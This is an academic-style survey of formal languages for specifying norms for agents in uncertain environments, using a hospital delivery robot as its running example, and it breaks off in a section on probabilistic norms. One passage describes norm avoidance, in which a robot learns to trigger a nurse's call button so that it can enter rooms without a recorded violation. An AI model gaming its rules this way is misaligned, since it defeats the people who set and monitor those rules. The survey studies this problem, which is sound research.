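# Specifying norms for agents in stochastic, partially observable environments

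## What norms are, and why uncertainty makes them hard to state

A norm is a rule that makes some behaviour obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent, and that the agent can break. Examples include traffic laws, the custom of queuing, and a hospital's rules about who may enter a room and when. In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. To specify a norm formally, researchers write it in a language precise enough for a computer to check whether a given stretch of behaviour complies. This work draws on logic, law, the social sciences and formal verification, which proves properties of software before anyone runs it.

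Stating a norm becomes hard when the environment is stochastic, meaning that the same action can have different results, and partially observable, meaning that nobody has all the relevant facts. For example, a robot that carries medicines and meals around a hospital ward must not enter a patient's room during treatment. A sensor on each door indicates whether treatment is under way, but it is sometimes wrong. A human porter would follow the rule about treatment without much thought, but a programmer writing it down soon finds that it leaves much unspecified.

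### Kinds of norm

Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which set out what an agent must, must not or may do. *Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1957; first published in 1951) defines obligation and prohibition in terms of permission. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. With P for "permitted" and O for "obligatory", O(A) is short for not-P(not-A). The ward's rule can therefore be written as either a prohibition on entering or an equivalent obligation to stay out. The scheme also distinguishes acts that are merely permitted from acts that are indifferent, meaning that the agent may either do them or refrain. Smoking in a smoking compartment is indifferent because a passenger may do either. An obligatory act is permitted but not indifferent, because refraining from it is forbidden.

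Von Wright added a principle that an act and its omission cannot both be forbidden, because in ordinary speech people reject calling one act both obligatory and forbidden. Hospital rules can still make an act both, as when the pharmacy requires a robot to make a noon delivery inside room 12 and infection control bars it from entering.

Norms used in practice are nearly always conditional. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) writes "p is forbidden if q" as F(p | q), so the rule that the robot must not enter during treatment becomes F(enter | treatment). Permissions often serve as exceptions to such rules. If the robot may enter whenever a nurse calls it in, that permission overrides the prohibition on those occasions, and the robot violates no norm by entering.

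A constitutive norm defines what counts as what, without imposing a duty. In Alcaraz's example, carrying an item out of a shop without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the manager. The ward needs constitutive norms too, because its prohibition refers to "treatment" while its sensors detect bodies, voices and drawn curtains. Under these norms, a nurse changing a dressing counts as treatment, but a nurse chatting with the patient does not.

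### Constraints and goals

A locked door would keep a robot out of a room more reliably than any norm, but it would also keep out a robot bringing a drug that the nurse inside has just asked for. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints. Some agents will not comply, and the system has to deal with that, for instance by monitoring behaviour and applying sanctions. The paper quotes a 1993 remark by the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa that software specifications mostly rule out illegal behaviour from the start, and so cannot state what should happen when behaviour that is "illegal but possible" occurs.

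When an agent violates one obligation, another often comes into force, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order next. The paper's test forced a simulated agent to make the move that broke the primary obligation, then checked whether the contrary-to-duty obligation held in the resulting state. Similarly, a delivery robot that finds itself in room 12 during treatment ought to leave and alert the nurse. A specification that treats the entry as impossible cannot include that instruction.

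Norms also differ from goals because they limit how an agent may pursue what it is there to achieve. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot whose mission is to remind a person to take medication, help with the shower and make a simple breakfast, the quicker the better. The quickest order may clash with the household's expectations that breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person has time to linger over coffee. The robot could finish all its tasks and still violate these expectations, or it could stay idle all day, breaking no prohibition but achieving nothing.

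### Markov decision processes and the case against using reward alone

Most learning agents receive their goals as rewards. Whether a norm could also be expressed as a negative reward, or penalty, depends on some definitions.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent's world with a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the ward robot, a state records where the robot is and whether treatment is under way in each room, and the actions include driving on, waiting and entering. In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in.

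A trace is the sequence of states that one run of the system passes through (some writers call it a path or, with the actions included, a trajectory). A trace keeps the norm if the robot is in the corridor during treatment, still in the corridor when treatment is over, and then in room 12. If the norm forbids being in the room at all during treatment, a trace breaks it when at least one state has the robot inside and treatment under way. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed, which in an MDP can be as simple as a function from states to actions. Once a designer fixes the policy, only chance determines which trace occurs, and the designer can compute the probability that a run will break the norm.

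In reinforcement learning, the agent searches by trial and error for a policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ), the discounted sum of its rewards over time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to reading rewards as obligations because obligation, unlike reward, does not come in degrees, so no act is slightly forbidden. A reward can at most measure how good or bad an action is, or serve as a reason for or against it. They allow that an action is "right", relative to a reward function, when it belongs to the optimal policy. A defender of penalties can therefore reasonably reply that the obligation appears in the policy even if no single number expresses it.

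Skalse and Abate (2024) challenge this reply in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prove that one reward function can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several objectives only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. "First comply, then maximise deliveries" is not a weighted sum. Suppose policy A leads to an average of 0.010 forbidden entries and 200 deliveries a week, while policy B leads to 0.011 entries and 300 deliveries. The rule ranks A higher. With one point per delivery, and leaving discounting aside, a single reward function ranks A higher only if the penalty for an entry exceeds 100,000 points. If the difference in entries were a tenth as large and the difference in deliveries the same, the penalty would have to be ten times larger. Policies that randomise can make the difference in entries arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty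 ranks every pair correctly.

A hospital might well prefer policy B, since it makes a hundred extra deliveries a week with only about one more intrusion every twenty years. But the more reasonable instruction, to keep intrusions below some level and then deliver as much as possible, fails in the same way outside a few degenerate cases. So do requirements about what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown, for three ways of defining a task, that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. It also gave efficient procedures for finding such a function where one exists.

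These theorems prove less than they may seem to. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that does not change over time is the best policy under some reward. They set this aside because engineers rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the inferior ones correctly. A well-chosen penalty may therefore produce a compliant robot on a ward that its designer has modelled well, but it is a poor way to record what the norm was. Makarova and Abbas express the mission as a reward and the norm separately, as a logical formula that limits which policies are acceptable. However, the logic they use defines an obligation as whatever holds when the agent acts to maximise a value, so the definition of obligation still depends on value.

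### Hidden states and four kinds of uncertainty

An MDP assumes that the robot knows the current state, but the robot does not know whether treatment is under way. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards and adds a set of possible observations. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, write the observation probabilities as a function O(a, s, o), the probability of observing o after taking action a in state s. For the robot, this function describes how often the door sensor is right. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the states it may be in, for example 0.8 that treatment is under way in room 12 and 0.2 that it is not. Its policy must choose actions based on this belief or on the history of observations behind it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*,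 brought these techniques into AI from operations research. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that for large problems a computer cannot feasibly compute or even represent the full distribution, so agents use approximations, and a norm that refers to what the robot believes will in practice refer to one of these approximations.

*Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes a POMDP as handling uncertainty in both the effects of actions and the observability of states. Anyone who writes a norm must also deal with uncertainty about the overseer and about the meaning of words.

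An agent may not know what its action will lead to. Suppose the robot drives into room 12 while no staff are there, and a nurse comes in and begins treatment before it can leave. Whether this is a violation depends on whether the norm forbids entering the room during treatment or being in it during treatment. Under the second, stricter wording, the robot can keep its risk at zero only by never going in, so the norm has to tolerate some probability of violation if the patients are to get their lunch. Makarova and Abbas concede that such probability thresholds can look arbitrary (why 0.5 and not 0.51?), but answer that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider safety case.

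An agent may not know what state it is in. Suppose the sensor shows the room as free, but the robot goes in and finds a nurse halfway through changing a dressing. Entering was right given the robot's information but wrong given the facts. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) distinguishes between minimising violations, weighted by seriousness, relative to the agent's beliefs and relative to the actual facts, and gives conditions under which the results coincide. When those conditions fail, the hospital has to choose which standard to apply. Judging the robot only by its beliefs excuses it when its sensor is bad and gives its maker little reason to fit a better one, while judging it only by the facts blames it for errors it could not detect.

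The hospital oversees the robot with a monitor, a device that reads as much of the robot's trace as it can observe and reports violations. Suppose the monitor receives the robot's position and a log of door openings, but no information about treatment. It can determine that the robot entered room 12 at 10:40, but not whether that was wrong. A better sensor on the robot would help the monitor only if the monitor also received the readings. Conversely, a nurse's notes, filed an hour later, may show the overseer a violation that the robot could not have known about.

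Even with perfect sensors, an agent may not be able to tell whether a norm's words cover a new case. Suppose a hospital robot must not enter a room while treatment is under way. It is unclear whether a sleeping patient with a drip running is being treated, or whether the robot enters if it stops outside and reaches through the doorway to put a tray on the table. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's purpose, and that machine ethics has not yet addressed this problem. If the ward's rule protects privacy, looking in with a camera from the corridor is worse than reaching in with the arm, but if it protects against infection, only the arm matters. Constitutive norms can settle such cases, but only those that somebody anticipated. Probability doesn't help much either. A belief of 0.8 that treatment is under way makes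 sense, but a belief of 0.8 that a drip counts as treatment makes sense mainly as a forecast of how the ward's staff would rule.

### From deontic logic to learning agents

Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted, became an active field with von Wright's 1951 paper, though the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally was a forerunner in the 1920s. The operators in von Wright's first system applied to names of acts, such as "smoking", and could not be combined with plain statements of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* explains that the system therefore could not express a violation, since "p is obligatory and p is not the case" was not a well-formed formula. Other logicians soon let the operators apply to whole sentences, and von Wright followed them. In *Deontic Logics* he wrote that, as far as he knew, the first logic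 of conditional obligation was in a note he had published in 1956.

Computer scientists began studying norms seriously around the early 1990s. *Normative Systems* quotes Jones and Sergot as arguing in 1993 that law, computer systems and many other organisations are, at the right level of abstraction, all normative systems, meaning sets of interacting agents whose behaviour is governed by norms. Software agents were becoming a research field of their own, and *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) surveys six logical languages in which engineers could specify an agent and run the specification as a prototype. The example shared by all six is a seller of oranges that accepts, refuses or haggles according to its stock and the price offered. The seller has exact figures for both, which was typical of the period.

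Research on normative multi-agent systems joined the two lines of work. Boella and colleagues define such a system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and which specifies how, and how far, agents can change those norms. In *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues distinguish norms that agents use to decide what to do from norms enforced on them from outside.

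Learning agents have since made chance and partial knowledge central to the problem. Alcaraz argues that hand-written logical rules are transparent but struggle in large, uncertain environments, while agents that learn from penalties can handle such environments but give no guarantee of what they have learned. This has led to the current interest in hybrids, in which a reasoning component judges the behaviour of a learning one. Some recent work treats the norms themselves as uncertain. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents hold a probability distribution over which norms are in force and plan accordingly. They can check prohibitions one step at a time, but obligations persist, so each agent keeps a queue of those it has yet to meet. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) ranks actions by their expected deontic value and favours those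 that both reduce uncertainty and lead to better outcomes according to the norms.

Learning has also introduced a new way for norms to fail, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The agent games its norms, much as agents have long gamed their rewards. For example, if a nurse's call lifts the prohibition on entering a room, a robot that learns to set off the call button can enter every room without a recorded violation.

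### Writing, checking and revising

Whoever writes the robot's norm must decide what is forbidden (crossing the threshold or being inside), under what condition, until when, with what exceptions and with how much tolerance for bad luck. They must also decide whether compliance depends on the facts or on the robot's belief, what the robot must do after a breach, and which events count as treatment. The choice of formal language matters only after these decisions, though it limits which of them the written norm can record.

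Before the robot starts work, engineers use a model of the ward and the robot's policy to calculate whether the robot's traces will comply with the norm, or how likely they are to. Once the robot is running, a monitor checks the one trace that occurs. The results can disagree because the model of the ward may be inaccurate and the monitor may miss some of what happens.

Revision starts with a breach, a complaint or a change in the ward, and much of the skill is in finding the part that needs to change. Suppose the nurses report that a patient on a continuous drip has had no deliveries for two days. The constitutive rule is at fault because it counts a drip as treatment. The robot has followed the norm, the prohibition is sound, and a looser risk threshold would only let the robot intrude on other patients.

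## Choosing a formal language for the norm

Four formal languages are the main candidates for writing a rule like the ward's. Standard deontic logic is used to reason about what is obligatory, and linear temporal logic describes sequences of states. Defeasible deontic logic is designed for rules with exceptions. Conditional norms with deadlines are a simpler notation designed for monitoring.

This section formalizes the stricter wording of the ward's rule, that the robot must not be inside room 12 during treatment. Three complications test each language: the nurse's call (an exception), the duty to alert the nurse after entering without a call (a contrary-to-duty obligation), and the pharmacy's noon delivery, which is due even during treatment (a norm conflict). Most of this needs only four statements about the ward: *treatment*, *inside*, *alert*, and *called*, which is true from when a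 nurse calls the robot in until it has left. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic grew out of von Wright's 1951 system. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, present it as ordinary propositional logic with two axioms and a rule added:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
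- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- RN: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

Since Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p, D restates von Wright's principle that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. The logic links each possible world to a set of ideal alternatives, in which every norm is met, and Op is true at a world when p holds in all of its ideal alternatives.

The ward's rule becomes `treatment → O¬inside`. The natural way to add the exception is to write `called → P inside`, but this contradicts the rule when a nurse calls the robot in during treatment. The writer has to put the exception into the rule's condition, as `(treatment ∧ ¬called) → O¬inside`, and revise that condition whenever somebody thinks of another exception.

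Contrary-to-duty obligations cause worse trouble, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. His example has four premises, which sound consistent in English, and the logic derives a contradiction from them:

1. Og. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. O(g → t). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. ¬g → O¬t. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
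4. ¬g. He does not go.
5. Og → Ot, from line 2 by K.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by D. This contradicts line 7.

Line 7 follows from a conditional norm and a fact, a step called factual detachment. Line 6 relies on Jones's duty to go, even though he does not go, a step called deontic detachment. The ward example has the same structure. The robot ought to stay out. If it stays out, it ought not to alert the nurse, but if it goes in, it ought to alert the nurse. Once it goes in, the logic implies both that it ought to alert the nurse and that it ought not to.

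Rewording the premises does not help much, because it makes a substantive instruction redundant. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, since a conditional with a false condition is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why dropping axiom D to allow conflicting duties fails. Suppose the pharmacy's rule yields O inside and the ward's yields O¬inside. For any statement r, inside → (¬inside → r) is a theorem, so by RN it is obligatory. Two applications of K then give Or, without using D. Since r can be any statement, one conflict makes everything, including flooding the ward, both obligatory and forbidden, which logicians call deontic explosion.

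Many repairs use a two-place operator. O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p, and on a common reading it is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. O(alert/inside) is then consistent with a general obligation to stay out. But factual detachment fails on this reading, so O(alert/inside) and the fact that the robot is inside room 12 do not imply anything about what it ought to do now, which is what the robot needs to work out.

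José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who published a series of systems between 1997 and 2022, tried to keep detachment by separating ideal from actual obligations. The robot's ideal obligation is to stay out and disturb nobody, but once it is in, its actual obligation is to alert the nurse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two should guide action. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a more technical fault in the 2022 system. Suppose a student who can get only an A or a B ought to get the A, and one who can get only a C or a D ought to get the C. In both situations the student ought to get "A or C", so the axioms make "A or C" obligatory when all four grades are possible, and keep it obligatory when an A no longer is. This implies that a student who can get only a B, C or D ought to get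 a C, although a B is better. The proof is checked in Lean, a proof-checking language. Kjos-Hanssen also proved that in the strongest 1997 version, any model in which something is really ruled out contains exactly one forbidden world, and the only obligation is to avoid it, so that version cannot express a hospital's rules.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) drops the operator for "ought" and describes traces. Its basic operators are X ("in the next state"), G ("always from now on"), F ("eventually", not to be confused with F for "forbidden") and U ("until"). A formula is true of a trace if it holds at the first state. With the exception included, the ward's rule is

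G((treatment ∧ ¬called) → ¬inside).

Engineers have strong tools for checking whether a system satisfies such a formula, and many planners translate it into an automaton. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of how firms check their processes against regulations, reports that LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, but that researchers still dispute whether it suits them.

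*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) argues against expressing norms in temporal logic. An agent can violate an obligation without creating an inconsistency, whereas a trace on which G¬inside is true contains no entry. If G¬inside represents the prohibition, the condition "entering is forbidden and the robot enters anyway" becomes G¬inside ∧ inside, which is false on every trace, so the remedy attached to it never comes into force.

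Governatori's main example is an invented privacy act. It forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information unread makes up for the breach. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. A firm with no court order collects both and then destroys the personal information. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal. The LTL version of the act classifies the firm's conduct as compliant because of how it translates permission. Deontic logic defines permission as the dual of obligation, and the dual of G ("always") is F ("eventually"), so Governatori wrote "permitted" as "will eventually happen". The firm did collect personal information, so under this translation it had permission to do so.

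Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault. Nobody should expect "permitted" to mean "will happen". They wrote three LTL formulas that sort every possible trace of the privacy example into fully compliant, compensated or violating, and the firm's trace comes out as violating. The same scheme works for the ward. Writing *breach* for treatment ∧ ¬called ∧ inside:

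- fully compliant: G¬breach
- compensated: F breach ∧ G(breach → F alert)
- violating: F(breach ∧ ¬F alert)

F alert ("eventually alert") sets no deadline, which is too loose for a nurse in the middle of a procedure, but X alert would require the alert in the next state.

Governatori had already conceded that something like this might be possible, since the paradox shows only that one formalisation fails. His complaint was that someone must work out which norms apply when, and which traces break them, before writing the formulas. Both sides seem right. LTL can express the test for compliance exactly, so the strong claim that it cannot represent norms is false. But the formulas only specify which traces comply. They don't mark *called* as an exception or *alert* as a remedy, and if the hospital abolishes the nurse's call, someone has to find and edit every part of the formulas that depends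 on it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, similarly says that LTL is ideal for straightforward safety constraints, but that translating a body of legal or ethical norms into it by hand invites mistakes.

Conflicts between norms are less harmful in LTL than in standard deontic logic, but LTL does not resolve them. Suppose the specification also includes G(noon → inside) for the pharmacy. If treatment is under way at noon and nobody calls the robot in, every possible trace violates one formula or the other. LTL can show that no behaviour complies, but not which violation is less serious.

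### Defeasible deontic logic

In defeasible deontic logic, a norm is a rule whose conclusion stands unless something defeats it. Strict rules (→) admit no exceptions, and Neufeld uses them for constitutive norms. Defeasible rules (⇒) hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish the opposite one. A priority relation, written >, says which rule wins when two clash. The ward's rule needs three lines and a priority:

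- r1: dressing_change → treatment (a constitutive rule)
- r2: treatment ⇒ O ¬inside
- r3: called ⇒ P inside
- r3 > r2

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the exact conditions for drawing a conclusion. An obligation can be proved if a rule supports it, all of that rule's conditions are met, and every rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unmet condition or loses to a stronger rule. In our example, r2 yields the prohibition when there is no call, because r3's condition is not met. A call makes r3 apply and override r2, so the robot has explicit permission to be inside. If the writer had left out the priority of r3 over r2, a call would leave both the prohibition and the explicit permission unprovable, and entry would be permitted only in the weak sense that no prohibition can be proved.

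The compensation operator ⊗ specifies what the agent ought to do after a breach. Under the rule treatment ⇒ O ¬inside ⊗ alert, the robot ought to stay out during treatment and, if it does not, ought to alert the nurse. Both duties can hold at once without contradiction because the second takes effect only when the first is violated, so the rule avoids Chisholm's paradox.

The operator also affects whether an agent that breaches an obligation counts as compliant. Governatori and colleagues describe a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or failing that 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has committed two violations if the contract is written as three separate rules, but is compliant, if less than ideally, if it is written as one chain. The chain suits a contract that sets a price for each breach, but it suits the ward less well, since alerting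 the nurse does not undo the intrusion. A separate rule would be better there, with O ¬inside and inside as its conditions and O alert as its conclusion. The logic allows obligations to appear in a rule's conditions, so the robot can still derive what it must do next, and the breach stays on the record.

When obligations conflict, the logic is sceptical. In one of the paper's examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. With no priority between the rules, the logic derives neither the prohibition nor the duty. It would likewise derive no obligation for the robot at noon in room 12, which is much better than deriving that everything is obligatory but may not be much use. If the priorities contain no cycles and the given facts contain no clashing duties, the logic never derives that something is both obligatory and forbidden.

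Computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so a program can recompute them at every step. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" does this for an agent playing a version of Pac-Man. It turns each new state into a list of facts and queries a theorem prover about the proposed action. Alcaraz also uses defeasible norms for learning agents. The basic logic does not represent time, so if a duty arises at 11:50 and is due at 12:15, some other part of the system has to store it.

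### Conditional norms with deadlines

A conditional norm with a deadline has that memory built in. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, write such a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline, each described by a combination of simple statements about the current state. The ward's rule is

(treatment, prohibition(inside ∧ ¬called), ¬treatment).

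The norm takes effect in a state where treatment is under way and forbids the robot from being inside without having been called until a state where treatment is over. It stays in force until the robot obeys or violates it, even if the triggering condition stops holding before then.

The test for violation reads the trace one state at a time and stores a single yes-or-no flag, which starts at "no". In each state it does the following:

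1. If the condition holds, set the flag to "yes".
2. If the flag is "yes" and the norm is a prohibition, report a violation when the forbidden behaviour occurs and the deadline does not hold. Otherwise, if the deadline holds, set the flag back to "no".
3. If the flag is "yes" and the norm is an obligation, report a violation when the deadline holds and the required behaviour does not. Otherwise, if the required behaviour holds, set the flag back to "no".

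Suppose the robot waits in the corridor, treatment begins, and the robot then enters without a call. The flag is set in the second state, and the test detects a violation in the third. If treatment has already ended in the third state, the flag is cleared and entering is not a violation. Checking a trace takes time proportional to its length and constant memory.

Writing a norm as an obligation rather than a prohibition can change when, or whether, an agent violates it. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a 60 mph speed limit between two points on a road, written both as a prohibition on going faster and as an obligation to be at 60 before the end point. A car doing 70 violates the prohibition immediately, but violates the obligation only when it reaches the end. Their model has just one state between the two points. On a longer stretch, the two versions would allow different behaviour,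 because a driver could satisfy the obligation by being at 60 for a single moment and then speed up.

The contrary-to-duty case needs a second norm. In the full version, each norm also includes a sanction, a statement that becomes true in the state where the violation occurs. The designer can use that statement as the condition of the second norm. For example, (breach_recorded, obligation(alert), ¬inside) requires the robot to alert the nurse before it leaves. A robot that never left would never violate this norm, so a timer is a safer deadline.

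A conflict between two norms does not affect the others, because the monitor tests each norm separately and reports whichever one the robot broke. Deadlines can also remove a conflict. If the noon delivery is due by 12:15 and treatment ends at 12:10, the robot can meet both norms by waiting. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses a variant in which actions trigger norms and each norm has a penalty for violating it. In its earthquake scenario, the penalty is 5 units for building a shelter too soon after a shock and 10 for failing to stop distributing water after poison is detected, so an agent that cannot obey both norms has a reason to stop distributing the water.

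These norms express less than LTL does. Alechina and colleagues compare them with past-time LTL, which looks backwards with the operators Y ("in the previous state") and S ("since"). They translate every violation into that language. For a prohibition with condition c, forbidden behaviour φ and deadline d, the formula is

φ ∧ ¬d ∧ (c ∨ Y((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d))).

That is, the forbidden behaviour is happening, the deadline has not arrived, and either the condition holds now, or it held earlier and neither φ nor d has been true since.

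Many past-time formulas cannot be translated back into conditional norms. Duplicating every state in a trace preserves any violation of a conditional norm, because the test depends on the order of events and not on how many states they last. The same duplication can change whether a past-time formula is true. For example, inside ∧ Y(¬inside ∧ Y inside) is true when the robot has just returned after exactly one state outside the room. It is true at the end of the trace in, out, in, and false throughout in, in, out, out, in, in. A conditional norm therefore cannot require an alert "in the very next state". This limitation matters little on a ward, where the length of a step is an arbitrary feature of the software and a designer can add a timer as a further statement.

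### The four languages on the three test cases

| Language | Exception: a nurse calls the robot in | Contrary-to-duty: the robot is inside uncalled and must alert the nurse | Conflict: noon delivery during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Contradiction, unless written into the condition | Contradiction, or one premise becomes redundant | Contradiction; without axiom D, everything becomes obligatory |
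| Linear temporal logic | Written into the condition | Needs a separate formula for compensated traces | No trace complies; no ranking of breaches |
| Defeasible deontic logic | A permission with higher priority | Built in, through ⊗ or a rule triggered by the breach | No conclusion until someone sets a priority |
| Conditional norms with deadlines | Written into the condition or the forbidden behaviour | A second norm, triggered by the first one's sanction | Reports which norm was broken; ranking needs added costs |

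Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions and breaches best, and it is the only one of the four languages that keeps the exception separate from the rule. The two trace-based languages are best for anything involving time.

### Encodings in answer set programming and default logic

Recent work tries to get the benefits of defeasible reasoning from general-purpose tools. In answer set programming, the programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) expresses each obligation as a constraint that rejects any candidate world where the obligation is not met, unless other facts disable the constraint. In its version of Chisholm's example, the fact that Jones does not go disables the constraint that he must. This removes the contradiction and leaves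 one acceptable world, in which he neither goes nor tells his neighbours he is coming. The paper reports that the same method removes several other well-known paradoxes.

The drawback is that breaking an obligation cancels it. The same device handles the rule of etiquette that one should not eat with one's fingers unless served asparagus, so the encoding treats a breach much like an exception. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) had warned against this in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. In their example, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is better than a brown one but still violates the ban on fences. Their own encoding uses weak constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty, arranged in levels of importance. If an emergency with a child clashes with a dinner appointment, the solver gives the child priority,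 and the missed dinner remains as a penalty. Gupta and colleagues can also keep a trace of the breach by giving the switch a name such as "failed to return the car", but the programmer has to remember to do so. A hospital that wants to audit its robot should require this trace.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, work instead from default logic, in which a rule draws a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts its assumptions. They treat norms as rules of inference, each with a list of what must and must not follow from the premises. To write "stay out during treatment unless a nurse calls", one only has to add *called* to the list of things that must not follow. The approach differs from defeasible deontic logic mainly in how it handles conflicts. It is credulous, meaning that it accepts as many obligations as are consistent together and, where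 they conflict, puts the alternatives in separate sets. At noon, one set would require the robot to go in and another would require it to stay out. Piazza and Sabatini argue that a sceptical logic discards viable obligations too early. The credulous version shows a planner its options, but choosing between them requires some other method.

Engesser and Ciabattoni use a more restricted language, in which obligations and prohibitions apply only to simple statements such as "inside". They show that, with this restriction, reasoning in the basic fragment reduces to ordinary propositional logic. They then add conditional norms with factual detachment, including norms that specify when other obligations apply.

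### Choosing when states are uncertain

None of the four languages, in its basic form, mentions probability or belief. They differ in how easily a designer can add them.

LTL formulas and conditional norms are evaluated on traces, which is an advantage when actions have uncertain outcomes. Once the policy is fixed, the probability that a formula holds is well defined, and probabilistic operators build on it. Conditional norms are particularly easy to add, because putting the flag into the state at most doubles the number of states. Alechina and colleagues prefer them to past-time LTL partly because they are easier to approximate when a monitor cannot observe everything. However, if the condition is a momentary event, such as the start of treatment, one missed reading means the flag is never set. The sensor has more chances to detect a condition that persists, such as treatment being under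 way.

The argument for standard deontic logic and related modal logics is that they can be combined with logics of belief. Both use sets of possible worlds, so a designer can put both kinds of operator in one language and write norms about what the robot believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni combine their logic with a logic of belief in this way. For a single robot with a short list of rules, this advantage alone hardly justifies accepting Chisholm's paradox, and Engesser and Ciabattoni's choice of a weaker starting point suggests that a designer need not accept it.

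These languages can also be combined. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) mentions temporal defeasible logic, which combines defeasible rules with temporal operators. A simpler approach is to use defeasible rules to determine which norms are in force in each state and a separate temporal test to evaluate the trace.

Defeasible deontic logic handles late facts well, since it can withdraw a conclusion when a new fact defeats it, but missing facts are more dangerous. A rule does not apply if its condition is not among the known facts, so if the door sensor fails and reports nothing, *treatment* is absent and the prohibition lapses. With the compensation operator, a missing fact can instead trigger a duty. As Governatori and colleagues define it, the next duty in the chain comes into force unless the facts include fulfilment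 of the one before, so a robot that lost track of its position during treatment would start alerting nurses. The designer can make the main rule safer by reversing it, so that the robot must stay out unless the sensor reports the room free, and a sensor failure delays lunch rather than letting the robot in during treatment.

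## Writing norms when actions have uncertain outcomes

A temporal formula classifies each trace as compliant or violating. Because outcomes are uncertain, one policy can produce many different traces, so the norm must also limit the probability of a violating trace.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The city is a grid, and in each square the drone can try to move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other three directions. The drone earns 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 point in every other square, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route. The drone also ought to stay out of a children's playground on the way.

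### Why "never" becomes a probability

In LTL, the norm is G¬playground. Suppose the three wrong directions are equally likely, at 10% each. Then any move from a square beside the playground, even one directly away from it, has a 10% chance of ending inside. A flight with two such moves avoids the playground with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and a flight with three avoids it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If every route to the hospital passes beside the playground, the drone can guarantee compliance only by not delivering.

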